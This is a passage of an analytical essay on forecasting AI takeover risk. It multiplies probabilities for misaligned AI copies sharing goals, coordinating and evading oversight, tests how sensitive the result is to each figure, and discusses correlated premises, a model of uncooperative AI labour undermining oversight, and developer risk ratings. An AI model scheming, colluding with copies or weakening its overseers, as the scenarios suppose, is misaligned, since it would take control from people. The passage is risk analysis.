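| They share a misalignment | 25% | This is Carlsmith's 2023 figure for scheming |
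| They can act together on it | 50% | Agents have organised an attack, but not a secret rebellion |
| People fail to stop them | 40% | Developers can pause and replay copies, but have overlooked warnings |
| The result is catastrophic | 50% | The copies would still need people for electricity and repairs |

The product is 1.8%. The next table changes one probability at a time and leaves the others as they were.

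| Premise changed | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared misalignment | 5% | 0.4% | 60% | 4.3% |
| Coordination | 10% | 0.4% | 90% | 3.2% |
| Failure of oversight | 10% | 0.5% | 80% | 3.6% |

The estimate is a product, so doubling any factor doubles the result, wherever that premise comes in the argument. Shared misalignment moves the total most because it has the widest range, with a high value 12 times its low value, compared with 9 times for coordination and 8 times for oversight. Someone who was sure about how training works but unsure about coordination would rank the factors differently. The result is about 0.02% if all three factors take their low values and about 16% if they all take their high values. None of these values is absurd on present evidence, so this nearly thousandfold range fairly reflects how uncertain the risk is.

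Takeoff speed isn't one of the six premises, but it affects several of them. Suppose AI systems stay at human level for years. The chance that oversight fails might drop to 30%, but growing numbers of copies and robots might raise the second premise to 90% and the last to 60%. The product would still be 1.8%. If the stage lasted only months, oversight might fail 60% of the time, but the copies would have less time to cause a catastrophe themselves. If that lowered the last premise to 30%, the product would be 1.6%.

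The total danger could still be much greater in the fast case, because misaligned copies might build a misaligned superintelligence. If there is a 25% chance that the copies share a misalignment, a 60% chance that people miss it, and a 70% chance that a superhuman successor inherits it and takes over, the risk is 10.5%. That is several times the result for the copies alone, and it doesn't require them to rebel. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt said his median expectation was four or five years' worth of AI progress in one year once AI matches the best human AI researchers, which would be much closer to the fast case than to the slow one.

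### Why a long chain can give too low a figure

Judging each premise assuming the earlier ones are true is hard, because the same facts often make several premises true at once. For example, poor training methods might produce both a shared misalignment and a habit of helping other copies, and a company careless enough to use those methods would probably have poor monitoring too.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be bad or good in this respect.

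| | Bad world | Good world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared misalignment | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Coordination | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Failure of oversight | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 25.2% | 0.1% | 12.7% |

The first three averages match the illustrative chain above, and multiplying them gives 5%. But the true probability that all three happen is 12.7%. With the other premises unchanged, this raises the total from 1.8% to 4.6%. A careful forecaster would reason that if the copies share a misalignment, the world is probably the bad one, and so would raise the probability of coordination from 50% to 74% and that of oversight failing from 40% to 68%. People who judge each premise separately will not make these adjustments.

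Forecasters may also avoid extreme probabilities. If an argument has ten premises that should each get 99%, the conclusion should get about 90%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 90% for any premise gets 35%. Critics call this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Kokotajlo, who raised this worry, gave an overall estimate of 65%, although his six figures multiply to 44%. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their median answers to the six questions, though part of that gap arises because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products.

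Carlsmith tested for the problem by reducing his argument from six premises to three. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admitted the test was weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also warned that a short argument can hide steps that need to be true. People who are asked directly for the probability of takeover may forget those steps, even though they still need to be true.

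Even a correct chain leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith therefore treated the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. For the argument from numbers, the other routes include a cascade of failures and a gradual loss of control. If each had an independent 2% chance, the probability of at least one of the three disasters would be 5.7%, about three times the chain's 1.8%.

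In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued that asking what must go wrong biases people towards low estimates, and that they should also ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Multiplying probabilities then makes the risk look large instead of small. For example, if safety requires four things and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all four happening is only 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of failure.

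Both ways of asking influence the answer. For a takeover by human-level copies, listing what must go wrong seems more natural, because the copies would have to succeed at several difficult things and people could stop them at each one. Lifland's approach suits the longer term better, because people would have to keep every later and more capable system safe, and success against human-level copies wouldn't guarantee success against those systems.

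### A model in which the factors affect one another

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* models how misaligned copies could weaken the oversight meant to catch them, which a chain of fixed probabilities can't represent. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI into a cooperative pool, which makes successors easier to oversee, and an uncooperative pool, which makes them harder to oversee. Each pool tends to reproduce itself. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative AI by accident, which the researchers call leakage.

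With their central assumptions, the uncooperative pool settles at about 25% of AI labour. This is a share of the work, not a probability of takeover, but it is well above the 10% that they somewhat arbitrarily treat as the start of high risk. The share falls to just under 10% if any one of these changes is made:

- leakage is half as high as they estimate;
- uncooperative systems reproduce their traits about 30% less effectively than cooperative ones;
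- detection and repair work three to six times better than they assume.

Leakage and the spread of uncooperative traits affect the outcome more than the systems' ability to evade detection does. This suggests putting more effort into how developers train each new generation, because monitoring alone would have to improve a great deal to have the same effect. Takeoff speed also matters. In a typical bad run, the uncooperative share passes 20% when AI contributes ten times as much as people to building AI, about 1.4 years after the two contributions were equal. In the fastest bad runs, that interval is about five months.

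The central result is probably too pessimistic for present systems, because the researchers treat all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, which they say isn't true today. If only a small part of it ever reproduces itself, the uncooperative pool stays small. But some uncooperative traits may spread much better than others, which would increase the risk. The model is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting what will happen, but it replaces a vague disagreement about doom with quantities that researchers could try to measure. For example, they could apply new tests to old AI systems and see how much misbehaviour the original tests missed.

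### Developers' ratings of their own models

AI companies also publish risk ratings, which can look far more reassuring than the forecasts. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July 2026 as low, and METR agreed. Such ratings cover particular models with the safeguards in place at the time, while most of the forecasts cover decades and concern systems that nobody has built yet.

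The overall risk can be high even if each model's risk is rated low. If a developer released 20 models one after another and each had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%. Later models would also be more capable, so their risks would probably rise unless safeguards improved as quickly.

The rating also does little to settle the wider disagreement, because optimists and pessimists both expect models below human level to pose a fairly low risk of takeover, and so both would predict a low rating. A high rating would be much more informative, but publishing one could hurt the developer, which is a reason to have outsiders such as METR check the result. A word like "low" is also vague, since the company could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

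### How far to trust the numbers

The most common objection to these probabilities is that they are subjective, and the forecasters acknowledge this. Carlsmith found that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Christiano said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, and that people should read his figures as having half a significant figure.

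Starting from historical frequencies can make the estimates less subjective. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected sets of events that a takeover or extinction caused by superhuman AI might belong to. The resulting starting probabilities were much higher for AI gaining substantial control over the world than for AI making people extinct. Somebody still has to decide which events are similar enough to count, and Freitas-Groff described the exercise as rough and dependent on judgement.

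Carlsmith defends subjective numbers by arguing that a phrase like "significant risk" is just as subjective and much harder to disagree with. This seems right. Without numbers, nobody would have known that he and the superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether people could contain the damage. But numbers look more precise than they are, and multiplying six guesses doesn't make the result any more reliable than the guesses. These estimates are a reasonable basis for concluding that the risk isn't negligible, but not for choosing a policy based on the difference between 5% and 8%.

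A second objection is that people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study the danger and publish estimates. Carlsmith acknowledged that this selection applied heavily to him and to the people he discussed the subject with most. Financial interests may also affect judgement. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, who is also a co-founder, so he has a large stake in the company.

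Comparing the specialists with superforecasters, whose skill is in forecasting generally, partly tests whether selection raises the specialists' estimates. The superforecasters' lower figures suggest that it does. Carlsmith lowered his confidence in response, since he would have raised it if their numbers had been higher. He lowered it only somewhat, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their record on questions about the distant future is less proven. A participant in the persuasion tournament, commenting on his post, said that their group barely argued and that most superforecasters hadn't studied the arguments in depth. It isn't obvious that careful generalists who spent little time on a question give better answers than specialists who may have spent too long among people who agree with them.

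Selective reporting can also push published figures down. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that cautious writers tend to publish the low end of what they believe, citing a 2017 summary by 80,000 Hours that put the risk of a severe catastrophe within a century at 1 to 10%. The reader believed, based on private correspondence, that more than 80% of specialists put it above 10%. That evidence is weak because outsiders can't check the correspondence, but writers who want to sound reasonable do have a motive to understate the risk.

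The third objection is that the estimates change with the question. The superforecasters gave 1% to Carlsmith's catastrophe and 6% to a similar one. Much of this difference is justified, because the second question runs to 2200 instead of 2070 and assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, which they gave a 40% chance. Multiplying 6% by 40% to remove that condition gives 2.4%, a little over twice the first estimate, and the extra 130 years might explain the remaining gap. Christiano's estimates range from 11% for most people dying because of an AI takeover to 46% for an irreversibly damaged future, and he regards these as consistent.

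Time spans also explain part of the disagreement between groups. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. They disagreed less when they considered longer periods, so some of the sceptics seem to expect serious danger later rather than never. The two groups also had different main uncertainties, so the same news could change one group's views but not the other's. The worried group was mainly uncertain about alignment research, while the sceptics were mainly uncertain about the development of lethal technologies and whether AI systems would demonstrate harmful power-seeking.
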